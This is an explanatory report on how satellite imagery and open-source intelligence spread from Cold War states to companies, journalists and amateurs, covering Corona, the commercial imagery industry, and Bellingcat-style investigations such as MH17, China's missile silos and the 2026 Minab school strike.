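# How satellite imagery and open-source intelligence spread beyond states, and what this teaches about AI models

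## Background on spy satellites, image quality and open sources

Satellite imagery is any picture of the Earth made by an instrument in orbit. From 1960 until the 1990s, the American and Soviet governments held almost all the detailed pictures and employed nearly everyone who could interpret them. Companies now sell sharper images than the first spy satellites took, and journalists and hobbyists publish analysis that once came only from intelligence agencies. *Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from a few states to other states, firms and individuals. Governments have tried to slow the spread of satellite imagery with licences, limits on sharpness, orders to stop imaging, and purchases that kept pictures from other buyers. Imagery offers several decades of results for judging which of these controls slowed the spread, and for how long. Governments now face a similar question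 about AI models.

### The Cold War monopoly

In the 1950s American officials knew little about Soviet missiles and feared there were many. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union until Soviet forces shot one down in 1960. Corona, a secret satellite programme run by the CIA and the US Air Force, took over that August after a dozen failed missions. Its satellites exposed film in orbit and dropped it in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air by its parachute. The first successful mission brought back 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to *CORONA*, by the NRO (the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites).

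The early pictures had a ground resolution of 40 feet (about 12 metres), which is enough to find an airfield but not to pick out a truck. Later cameras reached 5 to 7 feet (roughly 2 metres). The programme flew 145 missions before it ended in May 1972.

Early spy satellites were used mainly to count weapons. In mid-1961 American agencies credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September a memorandum in the State Department's published records called that figure "probably too high", and the agencies' next joint estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut it to between 10 and 25. According to that estimate, analysts knew what to look for because they had learned that installations at Soviet test ranges closely resembled those in the field. They identified confirmed or possible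 launch complexes at two unsuspected places and ruled out many suspected ones. Even so, they claimed good coverage of only a little over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number of launchers at about 50. The government still withholds the lines that would show which source supplied what, but the CIA credits Corona with ending the "missile gap", the fear that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead.

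Once the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers, they could agree to limit them. They signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972, one day after the last Corona launch. In Article XII, each agreed to check compliance by its own "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covers spy satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately hide things from them. The companion agreement on offensive missiles, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), has the same clauses.

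The Soviet Union first put a Zenit reconnaissance satellite into orbit on 26 April 1962, according to LePage's *Vostok*. It took pictures with a resolution of 10 to 15 metres and returned to Earth with both the camera and the film. The NRO's *More Declassified History* lists two successors to the American Corona satellites: Gambit, from 1963, for photographing particular targets in detail, and Hexagon, from 1971, for searching wide areas.

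The American and Soviet governments said very little about their spy satellites. The NRO (2024) acknowledges that most members of Congress did not know the agency existed during its first three decades, and Corona's pictures stayed secret until President Clinton declassified most of them in 1995. This secrecy made the satellites easier for other countries to tolerate. According to *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* in Issues in Science and Technology, India and Pakistan may not have liked American and Soviet cameras passing over them, but neither objected much while the superpowers didn't share pictures of one country with the other.

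### The parts of the capability

A camera in orbit is of little use by itself. Thompson (2007), in *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007*, treats satellite imaging as one large system of satellites, rockets, ground stations, software, data and people, in which most parts cannot work without the others. Six parts matter for following its spread:

- the sensor, which records the image;
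- launch, which puts the sensor in orbit;
- tasking, the power to decide where it points;
- the downlink, which carries the image to a ground station;
- analysis, the skill of working out what the image shows;
- knowledge from other sources, which tells an analyst where to look and what a shape is likely to be.

Each part can spread at its own pace, and which part is scarce changes over time. For the American agencies in the 1960s, it was the downlink. Film capsules took days or weeks to reach an analyst, so the Air Force tried a satellite that developed its film on board, scanned it and radioed the result to the ground. The programme's chief concluded that such a satellite would need 40 days to deliver what a film capsule could hold after three days. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* traces the solution to 1963, when the CIA's Albert Wheelon, watching a football game on television,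 reasoned that if a satellite could relay a broadcast, it could also relay intelligence pictures. Wheelon and a colleague then visited Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, to see light-sensitive chips that the company hoped to put in videophones. So even the most secret part of the system drew on civilian research. The resulting satellite, the KH-11 KENNEN, launched on 19 December 1976, according to an NRO brochure cited by The Space Review.

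Newspapers and broadcasters were short of skilled analysis. They could buy civilian satellite pictures by the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but some of them got the number of burning reactors wrong. In 1998 the media reported the wrong locations for India's nuclear test sites. CIA analysts in 1961 could compare their pictures with what they already knew about Soviet test ranges, but newsrooms had no comparable knowledge. Controls on pictures therefore have the most effect when users lack pictures, and add little when users lack the skill to interpret them.

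### How to describe an image

*Ground sample distance* is the width on the ground of one image pixel, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. At 30 centimetres, a family car about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills roughly 15 pixels by 6, and an analyst can tell it from a lorry. At 3 metres it fills a pixel or two, and at 10 metres it shares a single pixel with the road around it. Halving the ground sample distance quarters the area that each pixel covers, so the same town needs four times as many pixels. Penn State's *Resolution* sets the threshold for "high-resolution" at a metre or less, though older documents often set it at 10 metres. Film has no pixels, so the NRO gives Corona's sharpness as ground resolution, the smallest size at which an object still stands out from its neighbours. This is close to ground sample distance but not identical.

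*Revisit rate* is how often a satellite, or a group of them, can photograph the same place. A satellite that passes over a supermarket car park only on Sunday mornings will never record the Saturday crowd, however sharp its pictures are. Satellites that take sharper pictures tend to revisit less often. As Orbital Radar explains, a sensor with finer pixels usually covers a narrower strip of ground on each pass, so a single satellite takes longer to photograph the same spot again. Operators can get both sharp pictures and frequent revisits by flying more satellites.

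*Latency* is the time between taking an image and a customer receiving it. How much it matters depends on what the image is for. Film was good for counting bombers and submarines, whose numbers change little in a fortnight, but poor for following a crisis. KENNEN was faster. On 21 January 1977, President Carter was looking at its photographs of his inauguration the day before.

*Tasking* means ordering a satellite to take a new image. Customers can also buy existing images from an *archive*, which saves waiting for a satellite to pass over but limits them to what has already been photographed. Only archive images can show what a place looked like before anyone had a reason to look.

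Ordinary cameras depend on sunlight and clear skies. *Synthetic aperture radar*, or SAR, sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes, like a camera with a flash, and the pulses also pass through cloud. For a given wavelength, a sharper radar image needs a longer antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that a satellite using 5-centimetre waves would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres. SAR avoids this by combining echoes that a short antenna collects at successive points along its orbit, so that they act as one very long antenna. SAR images look less like photographs than optical images do and take more processing. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* noted in 2002 that radar had developed more slowly than optical imaging because it cost more and was harder to use.

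### Open-source intelligence

*Open-source intelligence*, or OSINT, is intelligence produced from material that anyone can lawfully find or buy. The official American definition, in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), covers "publicly or commercially available information", which includes commercial satellite images.

States built the first large OSINT services to listen to foreign radio. *Tracing Global History through the BBC Monitoring Service* (White, 2022) describes how the British Foreign Office began following foreign broadcasts in 1935 and how the BBC set up a monitoring service for the government and its intelligence agencies in August 1939. In the United States, private bodies started first. CBS ran a listening post in San Francisco, and Princeton University opened one in 1939 with Rockefeller money. Federal funding for what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service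 did not arrive until 26 February 1941. In its first analytic report, on 6 December 1941, the service warned that Tokyo's broadcasts had become more hostile and stopped appealing for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The British and American services became partners that month and later divided the world's broadcasts between them. The American service ran for nearly 70 years, according to *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008* (Leetaru, 2010).

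Anyone with a good short-wave set could hear many of the same broadcasts, but turning them into intelligence every day took a state's money and reach. People who could understand the broadcasts through the static were scarce. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* describes how a recruiter toured the camps where the US government had interned Japanese Americans, interviewed 174 people, tested 100 and judged 22 of them well qualified. Five of the best agreed to join, but another agency took at least one of them before he could start.

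### Availability, substitution and the companies

Two more terms help in judging whether a control has any effect. *Foreign availability* means that a comparable product is already on sale from suppliers outside the controlling state's reach. *Substitution* means that a user refused by one supplier gets the same thing from another. Foreign availability came early in imagery, partly from within the old monopoly. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, photographs from Resurs-F, a civilian descendant of Zenit, went on sale. By 1999 a Russian firm and two American partners were selling pictures with a resolution of 1.5 metres, so after an American refusal to sell a 2-metre image of an airfield, a determined buyer could have found another supplier with little trouble.

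The monopoly on detailed satellite pictures lasted some 26 years, from Corona's 12-metre pictures in 1960 to 1986, when the public could buy 10-metre pictures from the French satellite SPOT. Secrecy explains part of that gap, but so do the price of rockets and the shortage of customers. Pictures from the American civilian satellite Landsat, which began in 1972 with a resolution of 80 metres, sold so poorly that an attempt to privatise it in the 1980s collapsed. Investors also stayed away from technology that the government might restrict, so the prospect of controls may have held firms back before any were applied to them. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that a particular rule caused it. Cases where a supplier had the picture, a customer wanted it and a government intervened are better evidence.

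A few companies appear in most of those cases today. Planet, an American firm, uses a large fleet of small satellites to photograph most of the world's land every day at about 3 metres per pixel. It also has a smaller group of satellites that take images at about 50 centimetres per pixel. Vantor, another American firm, was formerly called Maxar and before that DigitalGlobe. Its sharpest images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel, which the European company Airbus matches with its Pléiades Neo satellites. China's suppliers include Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates the Jilin-1 satellites, and the state-owned China Siwei. American and European licences do not bind either company.

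### Milestones

- August 1939: The BBC sets up its monitoring service.
- February 1941: The United States funds its own foreign broadcast monitoring.
- August 1960: Corona returns the first film from orbit.
- April 1962: The first Soviet Zenit satellite reaches orbit.
- May 1972: The superpowers agree not to interfere with each other's means of verification.
- December 1976: The United States launches KENNEN, which sends its pictures down by radio.
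- 1986: France's SPOT brings 10-metre pictures to the open market.
- 1992: Congress creates a licensing procedure for private imaging satellites, as the Congressional Research Service records.
- September 1999: The American firm Space Imaging launches Ikonos, with a resolution of 0.82 metres.
- 2001: The US government buys exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of the Afghan war zone.
- 2017: Planet begins photographing nearly all of the Earth's land every day.

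## How high-resolution satellite imagery became a commercial product

### The failed sale of Landsat

The American government tried to create a commercial imagery industry before there were enough customers for one. Geologists, foresters and map-makers found Landsat's pictures useful, but its main customers were scientists, teachers and government agencies. President Carter's administration made private operation a goal in the late 1970s. President Reagan's administration continued to pursue it, largely to cut the federal budget, although three official studies in 1983 had advised that the market was not ready. Two of them concluded that sales could not support a private system until well into the 21st century, according to Thompson.

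Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act in July 1984. By October 1985, EOSAT, a joint venture of the electronics company RCA and Hughes Aircraft, was running the government's Landsat satellites. The government still owned them and had promised subsidies, but EOSAT could not rely on the money. In several years the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), asked Congress for no operating funds because the two satellites had outlived their planned lives. The law also required EOSAT to sell to everyone on the same terms, so it could not offer discounts to large buyers. EOSAT raised its prices to make up for the unreliable subsidies, and demand fell. Between 1984 and 1988 its revenue never exceeded what NOAA had earned in 1984.

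The Gulf War of 1991 helped end the experiment. The Defense Department spent an estimated $5 million to $6 million on Landsat pictures during the war, and in 1992 Congress returned the programme to government control. EOSAT's one new satellite, the $256.5 million Landsat 6, fell into the Pacific in 1993.

### French and Russian competition

France had been planning its own satellite since the early 1970s. SPOT-1, launched in February 1986, took pictures at 10-metre resolution, compared with 30 metres for Landsat's best. It also had a movable mirror, so it could photograph a place from a neighbouring orbit instead of waiting to pass directly overhead. The company that sold the pictures, SPOT Image, belonged to the French space agency, the national mapping institute and several aerospace firms. SPOT was therefore a state project that sold its pictures commercially, and the French government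 also used the satellites for reconnaissance.

Nine weeks after SPOT's launch, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. SPOT photographed the plant on 1 May 1986, while Soviet officials were still telling the outside world very little. News organisations could show the site without asking any government for a picture. By 1989 SPOT's pictures were outselling Landsat's, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

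The Soviet Union began selling satellite pictures with 5-metre resolution in the late 1980s, and Russia followed with 2-metre pictures in the early 1990s. The sellers badly needed foreign currency, and they used film cameras of the kind that Soviet mapping and intelligence services had used. In the 1960s, only a superpower could have taken such pictures. But customers could not count on getting a recent picture of a particular place, because the film had to come back from orbit and Russia's space programme deteriorated for a decade after the Soviet collapse.

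American officials had to choose between letting their own firms compete and leaving the market to France, Russia and India. To help American firms compete, Congress passed a new law in 1992, and President Clinton loosened the limits on foreign sales in 1994. Thompson shows that the 1992 law's licensing clause repeats the 1984 one almost word for word, which makes it hard to credit the new law with creating the industry. Firms could have applied for licences during the eight years between the two laws, but none received one until 1993.

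Most of what had changed in between was political, technical and commercial rather than legal. The Cold War had ended, so investors worried less about government interference. Personal computers could now handle large image files, and mapping software let farmers, planners and oil companies use them. Sales by foreign suppliers had also weakened the case for restricting American firms. These changes all came within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered, but legal permission was clearly not enough by itself. By 1999 the government had licensed 13 companies, and investors had put an estimated $1.2 billion into the business.

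### Ikonos and the satellites after it

The first American firms took on great technical risk, and four of the first seven high-resolution satellites they launched failed. EarthWatch, later DigitalGlobe, launched EarlyBird in December 1997 and lost it after about three days. Space Imaging's first Ikonos failed to reach orbit in April 1999. Its second, launched that September, worked and let the public buy images with a resolution of about a metre. EarthWatch lost its first QuickBird in 2000 and succeeded with another in October 2001. A third firm, Orbimage, lost OrbView-4 in 2001 and got OrbView-3 into orbit in 2003.

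The surviving firms led the world in image resolution. QuickBird's pictures had a resolution of about 60 centimetres. DigitalGlobe's WorldView-1 reached 50 centimetres in 2007, and its WorldView-3 reached about 30 in 2014. By then, both optics and American rules on what firms could sell helped determine how quickly resolution improved.

Customers outside government were slower to appear. Forecasts made in the late 1990s for the size of the market in 2000 ranged from $2 billion to $20 billion. At the time, American intelligence agencies were spending only about $5 million a year on commercial satellite images.

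### The government as the main customer

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought much larger orders. In January 2003 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses imagery for the American military and intelligence services, announced the first of several multi-year contracts. That April a new presidential policy told agencies to rely on commercial pictures as far as practical. In 2017 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) took over the buying from the NGA.

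| Year | Contract | Suppliers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | ClearView | Space Imaging | $120 million to $500 million over up to five years |
| 2003 | ClearView | DigitalGlobe | $72 million to $500 million over up to five years |
| 2003 | NextView | DigitalGlobe | about $500 million |
| 2004 | NextView | Orbimage | about $500 million |
| 2010 | EnhancedView | DigitalGlobe, GeoEye | about $7.3 billion planned over ten years |
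| 2018 | EnhancedView Follow-On | DigitalGlobe, by then part of Maxar | up to $900 million over three years |
| 2022 | Electro-Optical Commercial Layer | Maxar (now Vantor), Planet, BlackSky | $4 billion over up to ten years |

Besides buying images, NextView helped pay for two satellites that did not yet exist, WorldView-1 and GeoEye-1, and so took over some of the risk that private investors had carried in the 1990s.

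The firms depended heavily on this money. Within a decade, three American suppliers of high-resolution pictures merged into one, and each merger followed the loss of a government contract. Space Imaging, which had opened the market with Ikonos, lost the second NextView contract to Orbimage in 2004. Less than two years later, Orbimage bought Space Imaging and renamed the combined company GeoEye. In 2012 budget cuts led the NGA to withdraw most of GeoEye's share of EnhancedView, and DigitalGlobe absorbed GeoEye in January 2013. DigitalGlobe became part of Maxar, now Vantor, in 2017.

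GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, gives the latest official figures. Over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, the NRO had an average of $200 million to $300 million a year available for optical images under the current contract, with a peak of $438 million. For radar, the average was at most $50 million a year, with a peak of $119 million. The figures are rounded to protect classified budgets, and they show the money available, so actual spending may have been lower. Commercial satellites also take over routine work, which frees the NRO's own satellites for the hardest targets.

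Such a dominant customer can also alarm its suppliers by planning cuts. In 2025 the Trump administration considered cutting the optical programme from $300 million a year to $200 million. The NRO requested no money for commercial radar in 2026, although the industry had expected about $30 million, according to Defense One (2025). Six suppliers wrote to Congress in protest in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025) reported that the House intelligence committee passed a bill in September that would restore the funds. Senate appropriators wanted to go further and create a separate programme for optical images and services, with at least $100 million a year from fiscal 2027, Defense Daily reported.

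Purchases of radar imagery then picked up again. In August 2026 the NRO chose Capella Space, ICEYE US and Umbra from five candidates for a new radar programme (Bennet, 2026, *Capella Space, ICEYE US & Umbra Lab Receive NRO Radar Commercial Augmentation*). The Space Force also spent $123.9 million on commercial data between January 2023 and September 2025, though much of that data concerns objects in orbit.

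### Small satellites and daily coverage

Ikonos and its successors were large and expensive, and losing one could ruin a firm. Three former NASA engineers founded Planet in 2010. The company built satellites about the size of a shoebox, weighing around 5 kilograms, from parts that the electronics industry already made in bulk. Each took fairly coarse pictures and lasted only a few years. Planet lost 26 of them when a rocket exploded in October 2014, but it continued operating.

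Small satellites could also share a rocket. In February 2017 an Indian launch carried 88 of Planet's satellites, giving the company enough to photograph nearly all the Earth's land every day. Planet has since operated more than 200 satellites. SpaceX began regular shared launches in 2021 at an advertised price of $1 million for up to 200 kilograms, a sum a start-up could raise from ordinary investors.

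Daily coverage let customers buy past images of places that nobody had ordered at the time. The older firms mostly photographed places that someone had ordered, so their archives held many images of capitals and war zones and few of anywhere else. Planet photographs everywhere by default, so a customer who learns in June that something happened at an obscure site in March can usually buy an image from March, clouds permitting. These images are too coarse to identify a vehicle, but they can show when a building appeared, and a higher-resolution satellite can then photograph the site in more detail.

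American firms were late to commercial radar satellites. *Leadership in the Remote Sensing Satellite Industry*, Kessler's report for NOAA from about 2008, found that Canada, Germany and Italy all had them while no American company operated one. Many of the executives Kessler interviewed blamed American restrictions on releasing radar data, but they had an interest in looser rules. Another explanation in the report is that American firms lacked comparable public funding. The Canadian government had paid 80% of the cost of its first radar satellite, and German public bodies had paid half the cost of TerraSAR-X.

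The breakthrough again came from making satellites smaller. In January 2018, the Finnish company ICEYE launched a radar satellite that weighed less than 100 kilograms, while the older TerraSAR-X weighed more than a tonne. The American companies Capella and Umbra later launched small radar satellites too.

China went from almost no commercial sales to a large fleet in about ten years. Kessler found no privately owned space companies there in 2008. The government opened the sector to private capital in 2014, and in October 2015 Chang Guang launched its first Jilin-1 satellites, which had a resolution finer than one metre. The company grew out of a state research institute, and the Jilin provincial government is one of its backers, so it is commercial in a looser sense than Planet is. Chang Guang has since put more than 100 satellites into orbit, the sharpest with a resolution of about 50 centimetres.

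### How far firms trailed governments

The table compares the first commercial supplier at each level with the first state system known to have reached it and with the first supplier from another country. Revisit rates are approximate because they depend on latitude and how far the satellite tilts.

| Year | Operator and satellite | Country | Resolution | Revisit | Years behind first known state system | Years ahead of first foreign rival |
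|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | SPOT Image, SPOT-1 | France | 10 m | 26 days overhead, a few days tilted | 26 (Corona, 1960, at 12 m) | 1 to 3 (Soviet film) |
| 1992 | Russian state film satellites | Russia | 2 m | irregular | 29 (Gambit, 1963) | 7 (Ikonos) |
| 1999 | Space Imaging, Ikonos | United States | 0.82 m, sold as 1 m | about 3 days | 32 to 36 (Gambit, 1963–67) | 7 (Israel, Russia and South Korea, 2006) |
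| 2001 | DigitalGlobe, QuickBird | United States | 0.6 m | 1 to 4 days | at least 34 (Gambit, by 1967) | 10 (France's Pléiades, 2011) |
| 2007 | Astrium, TerraSAR-X (radar) | Germany | 1 m | 2 to 11 days | about 19 (US Lacrosse, 1988, unofficial figure) | 0 (Italy, same year); 13 to first US firm |
| 2014 | DigitalGlobe, WorldView-3 | United States | 0.3 m | 1 to 5 days | unknown | 7 (Airbus's Pléiades Neo, 2021) |
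| 2017 | Planet, Dove satellites | United States | 3 m | daily, nearly all land | no earlier state system known | none known |

Firms trailed governments in optical resolution by roughly 26 to 36 years, but from Ikonos onwards foreign suppliers trailed the leading American firm by only seven to ten years. The gap between firms and governments may be larger, because the comparison relies on what governments have declassified. The US government describes the resolution of the later Gambit satellites only as "better than 2 feet" (0.6 metres), so no one outside government can date the first 30-centimetre picture. In 2019 President Trump published a spy-satellite photograph of an Iranian launch pad. Outside analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres, roughly three times finer than the best satellite pictures then on sale.

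Daily coverage in fair detail is the exception, because it spread from a company to the state. Government weather satellites had long imaged the whole Earth every day, but with pixels hundreds of metres wide or more. Governments had built their more detailed satellites to photograph chosen targets, and none is known to have covered all the world's land daily at about 3 metres before Planet did. The NRO now buys daily worldwide images from a company.

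### Governments buy whole satellites

Many governments still want their own satellites. Kessler found in 2008 that even close American allies considered independent reconnaissance necessary for their security, while the US government preferred to sell them images. Few could afford their own systems then. Small satellites have since lowered the cost, and firms now sell governments complete satellites or exclusive use of them, often marketed as "sovereign".

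In May 2025, Poland ordered three radar satellites from a consortium led by ICEYE for about €200 million. That December, the German armed forces awarded a contract worth about €1.7 billion to a joint venture of ICEYE and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall for radar images from a dedicated constellation. In September 2026, Planet (2026) announced that Germany's interior ministry had bought the exclusive right to direct dedicated high-resolution satellites, with the data held on European servers. Planet described Germany as the first civil government to buy this service.

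These deals give the buyers different degrees of independence. Poland's armed forces are buying the satellites. Germany's interior ministry is buying the right to decide where Planet's satellites point, and it no longer has to compete with other customers for time on them. But Planet is an American company, and if it operates the satellites under an American licence, the US government could still order it to stop.

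## How journalists and amateurs learned to do intelligence analysis

Satellite pictures became easy to buy long before they became easy to interpret. From about 2005, free tools gave outsiders much of the comparison material that newsrooms had lacked at the time of Chernobyl. A loose community of journalists, researchers and hobbyists taught itself the skills, largely by posting findings online for strangers to check.

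### Free maps, free data and phone videos

In June 2005 Google released Google Earth, which joins satellite and aerial photographs into a globe that anyone can search for free. Many of its sharpest pictures come from the same commercial satellites that serve governments. Google had acquired the software by buying Keyhole, a start-up funded in part by the CIA's investment fund. In 2009 Google added older pictures of each place, so users could see roughly when a wall or a runway had appeared. The newest picture may be months or years old, which makes Google Earth a poor way to follow a war, but it is a good reference map for working out where footage of the war was filmed.

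Governments also began giving their data away. The US Geological Survey had sold about 25,000 Landsat scenes in its best year. It made the archive free in 2008, and users downloaded a million scenes in under a year. The European Union's Copernicus programme has offered free data since it launched its first Sentinel satellite in 2014. Sentinel-1 carries radar, and the Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every five days with 10-metre pixels. Images at that resolution are too coarse to show a tank, but they can show a burned village or a large oil slick. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), Reuters used Sentinel images in May 2026 to identify a suspected spill near Iran's main oil terminal, and the investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar to map damage to buildings across Iran and the Gulf.

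People with phones often film events as they happen, which satellites rarely do. During the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, residents and fighters uploaded huge numbers of videos. Eliot Higgins, an Englishman who had no military training and spoke no Arabic, started a blog in 2012 that identified the weapons in these videos. He founded Bellingcat in July 2014.

Analysts also use signals from ships and aircraft. Most large ships must broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions, and many aircraft do the same. Hobbyists pick up the signals with cheap receivers and pool them on public websites. Crews can switch the transmitters off or fake a position, so analysts check the tracks against satellite pictures, as Bellingcat did with ships smuggling stolen grain.

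Training spread along with the material. Bellingcat publishes guides and runs workshops, and universities teach the subject. In 2020 the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, issued the Berkeley Protocol, which sets out how to collect and preserve online evidence so that courts can use it.

### From a claim to a finding

An investigation often starts with a claim, such as a post saying that a video shows an air strike from that morning. The analyst first looks for earlier copies, because people recycle footage from old wars. To find them, the analyst runs a reverse image search, which compares a still from the video with pictures on the web. An older copy disproves the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the video is new.

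The analyst then works out where the footage was filmed. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes how a reporter did this after a strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A source had said the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The reporter spent about half an hour following the road in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers, looking for the trees and building outline visible in a video of the wreckage. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the same trees, the building and the kerb pattern. Two other researchers independently reached the same coordinates. Software can now do part of this matching.

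Shadows help analysts work out when a video was filmed. If they know the place and the date, the direction of a shadow gives them the time of day, which SunCalc, a free website, can calculate. Shadows alone can't identify the date, because the sun follows almost the same path on 28 February as in mid-October. Satellite pictures can narrow down the date. If a building is standing in Friday's picture and in ruins in Sunday's, a video of its destruction must have been filmed between the two.

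Shadows also give heights. On level ground:

height = shadow length × tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

If a building casts an 8.4-metre shadow in a satellite picture taken with the sun 55 degrees above the horizon, about as high as it gets over Minab in late February, its height is the shadow's length times the tangent of 55 degrees. That is 8.4 × 1.43 = 12 metres, or roughly four storeys. With 50-centimetre pixels, misplacing the end of the shadow by one pixel changes the estimated height by 0.7 metres. The estimate is more precise when the sun is lower. At 20 degrees the same building casts a 33-metre shadow, and a one-pixel mistake changes the estimate by less than 0.2 metres. Sloping ground can cause much larger errors.

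Next, the analyst looks for evidence from a separate source. Two videos of an explosion filmed from opposite sides are stronger evidence than one video reposted by a thousand accounts. Even a party to a war can be a useful source if others can check its material. When Iran released satellite images of damaged American bases in 2026, Washington Post reporters laid them over the latest pictures they had from Planet and over coarser Copernicus images. The Iranian images appeared genuine, and older Planet images showed ten damaged structures that Iran had not included.

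Finally, the analyst publishes the steps of the analysis, usually as annotated pictures with matching features circled in the same colour. An intelligence agency can have colleagues with security clearances review a report in private, but amateurs rely on readers to find mistakes, and readers can do that only if they can repeat the analysis.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, days after Higgins founded Bellingcat, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Local people had posted photographs and videos of a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft missile launcher, travelling on a trailer through territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Bellingcat's volunteers worked out where each one was taken, estimated the time from the shadows and put them in order. Their report, *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), concluded that the launcher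 was unloaded in the town of Snizhne about three hours before the crash. Someone later filmed the launcher in Luhansk with one missile missing.

The volunteers then looked for the launcher in Russia. Russians had filmed a convoy leaving Kursk in June that included Buks of the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. Launchers of one model look alike when new, but they pick up different dents, repairs and worn paint. A later Bellingcat report used such marks to match the launcher in Ukraine to the unit in Kursk, according to The Moscow Times' *The Devil in the Details*. By 2016 Bellingcat had also worked out much of the brigade's command structure, and its *MH17* (2016) gave partly anonymised details of 14 officers in one battalion.

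Official investigators publicly named the same brigade on 24 May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat did. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that much of the investigators' evidence had already appeared in Bellingcat's reports. Both groups had studied many of the same pictures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate evidence.

The Hague District Court's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) places the launch in a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne. Besides photographs, videos and satellite images, the judges in the criminal trial relied on intercepted phone calls, phone-mast data, a protected witness and missile fragments. One bow-tie-shaped fragment came from the body of a crew member, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022). The court convicted three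 men in their absence of murder and acquitted a fourth.

### China's missile silos

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, announced that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. Earlier that year Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had described a Chinese missile training area where builders put domed shelters over silos during construction. Eveleth searched satellite pictures of China's northern deserts for similar domes and found them in a grid, about 3 kilometres apart. CIA analysts had looked for Soviet launchers in much the same way in 1961.

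A month later Kristensen and a colleague, Matt Korda, reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. They estimated that it would hold about 110 silos. Only 14 had domes and builders had cleared the ground for another 19, so they inferred the rest from the outline of the grid. In August an analyst at a US Air Force research institute found a third field, again using commercial images.

Some Chinese commentators replied that the Yumen site was a wind farm. The area does have many turbines, but these would not explain the domes or what looked like underground launch centres. The Pentagon confirmed all three fields that November and later counted at least 300 silos.

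American intelligence had probably learned little from the amateurs. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, responded to the Hami report by saying that the public was discovering what the command had said all along. But anyone could now check the evidence without trusting the Pentagon. The pictures could not show how many silos held missiles, and Lewis suggested that China might shuffle a small number of missiles among many silos. In December 2025 the Pentagon put the number of loaded silos at more than 100.

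### The school in Minab

The strike on the Minab school came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths, later identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Outside researchers found the school in less than a day, but establishing who had hit it was harder because Iran kept most foreign reporters out and had shut down the internet.

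Satellite pictures gave the first clues. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported at least seven separate explosions along a line of about 325 metres. That pattern fitted a planned attack on the naval base better than one stray rocket. Archive pictures suggested why the school was among the targets. It had once been part of the base and was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). An out-of-date target list could still have shown it as a military building.

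On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for a strike on a girls' school. The next day, Bellingcat published its analysis of a video from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, that showed a missile hitting a base while smoke was already rising from the direction of the school. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how researchers checked the video. They compared trees, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images, estimated the time from shadows, and looked for signs of editing or AI generation. They identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has among the countries fighting in the war.

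Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* complicated this account by examining two further videos, released by Iran's foreign ministry. One, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds. The fourth hits the area of the school, but the researchers could not tell whether it struck the school or another damaged building 100 metres away. Judging by the shadows, this video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30 and the Mehr video between 13:30 and 14:30. The Tomahawk in the Mehr video therefore belonged to a second wave, and the school was probably already in ruins when it landed. Photographs from Iran also showed Tomahawk fragments, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one of them, but Bellingcat could not confirm where the fragments were found.

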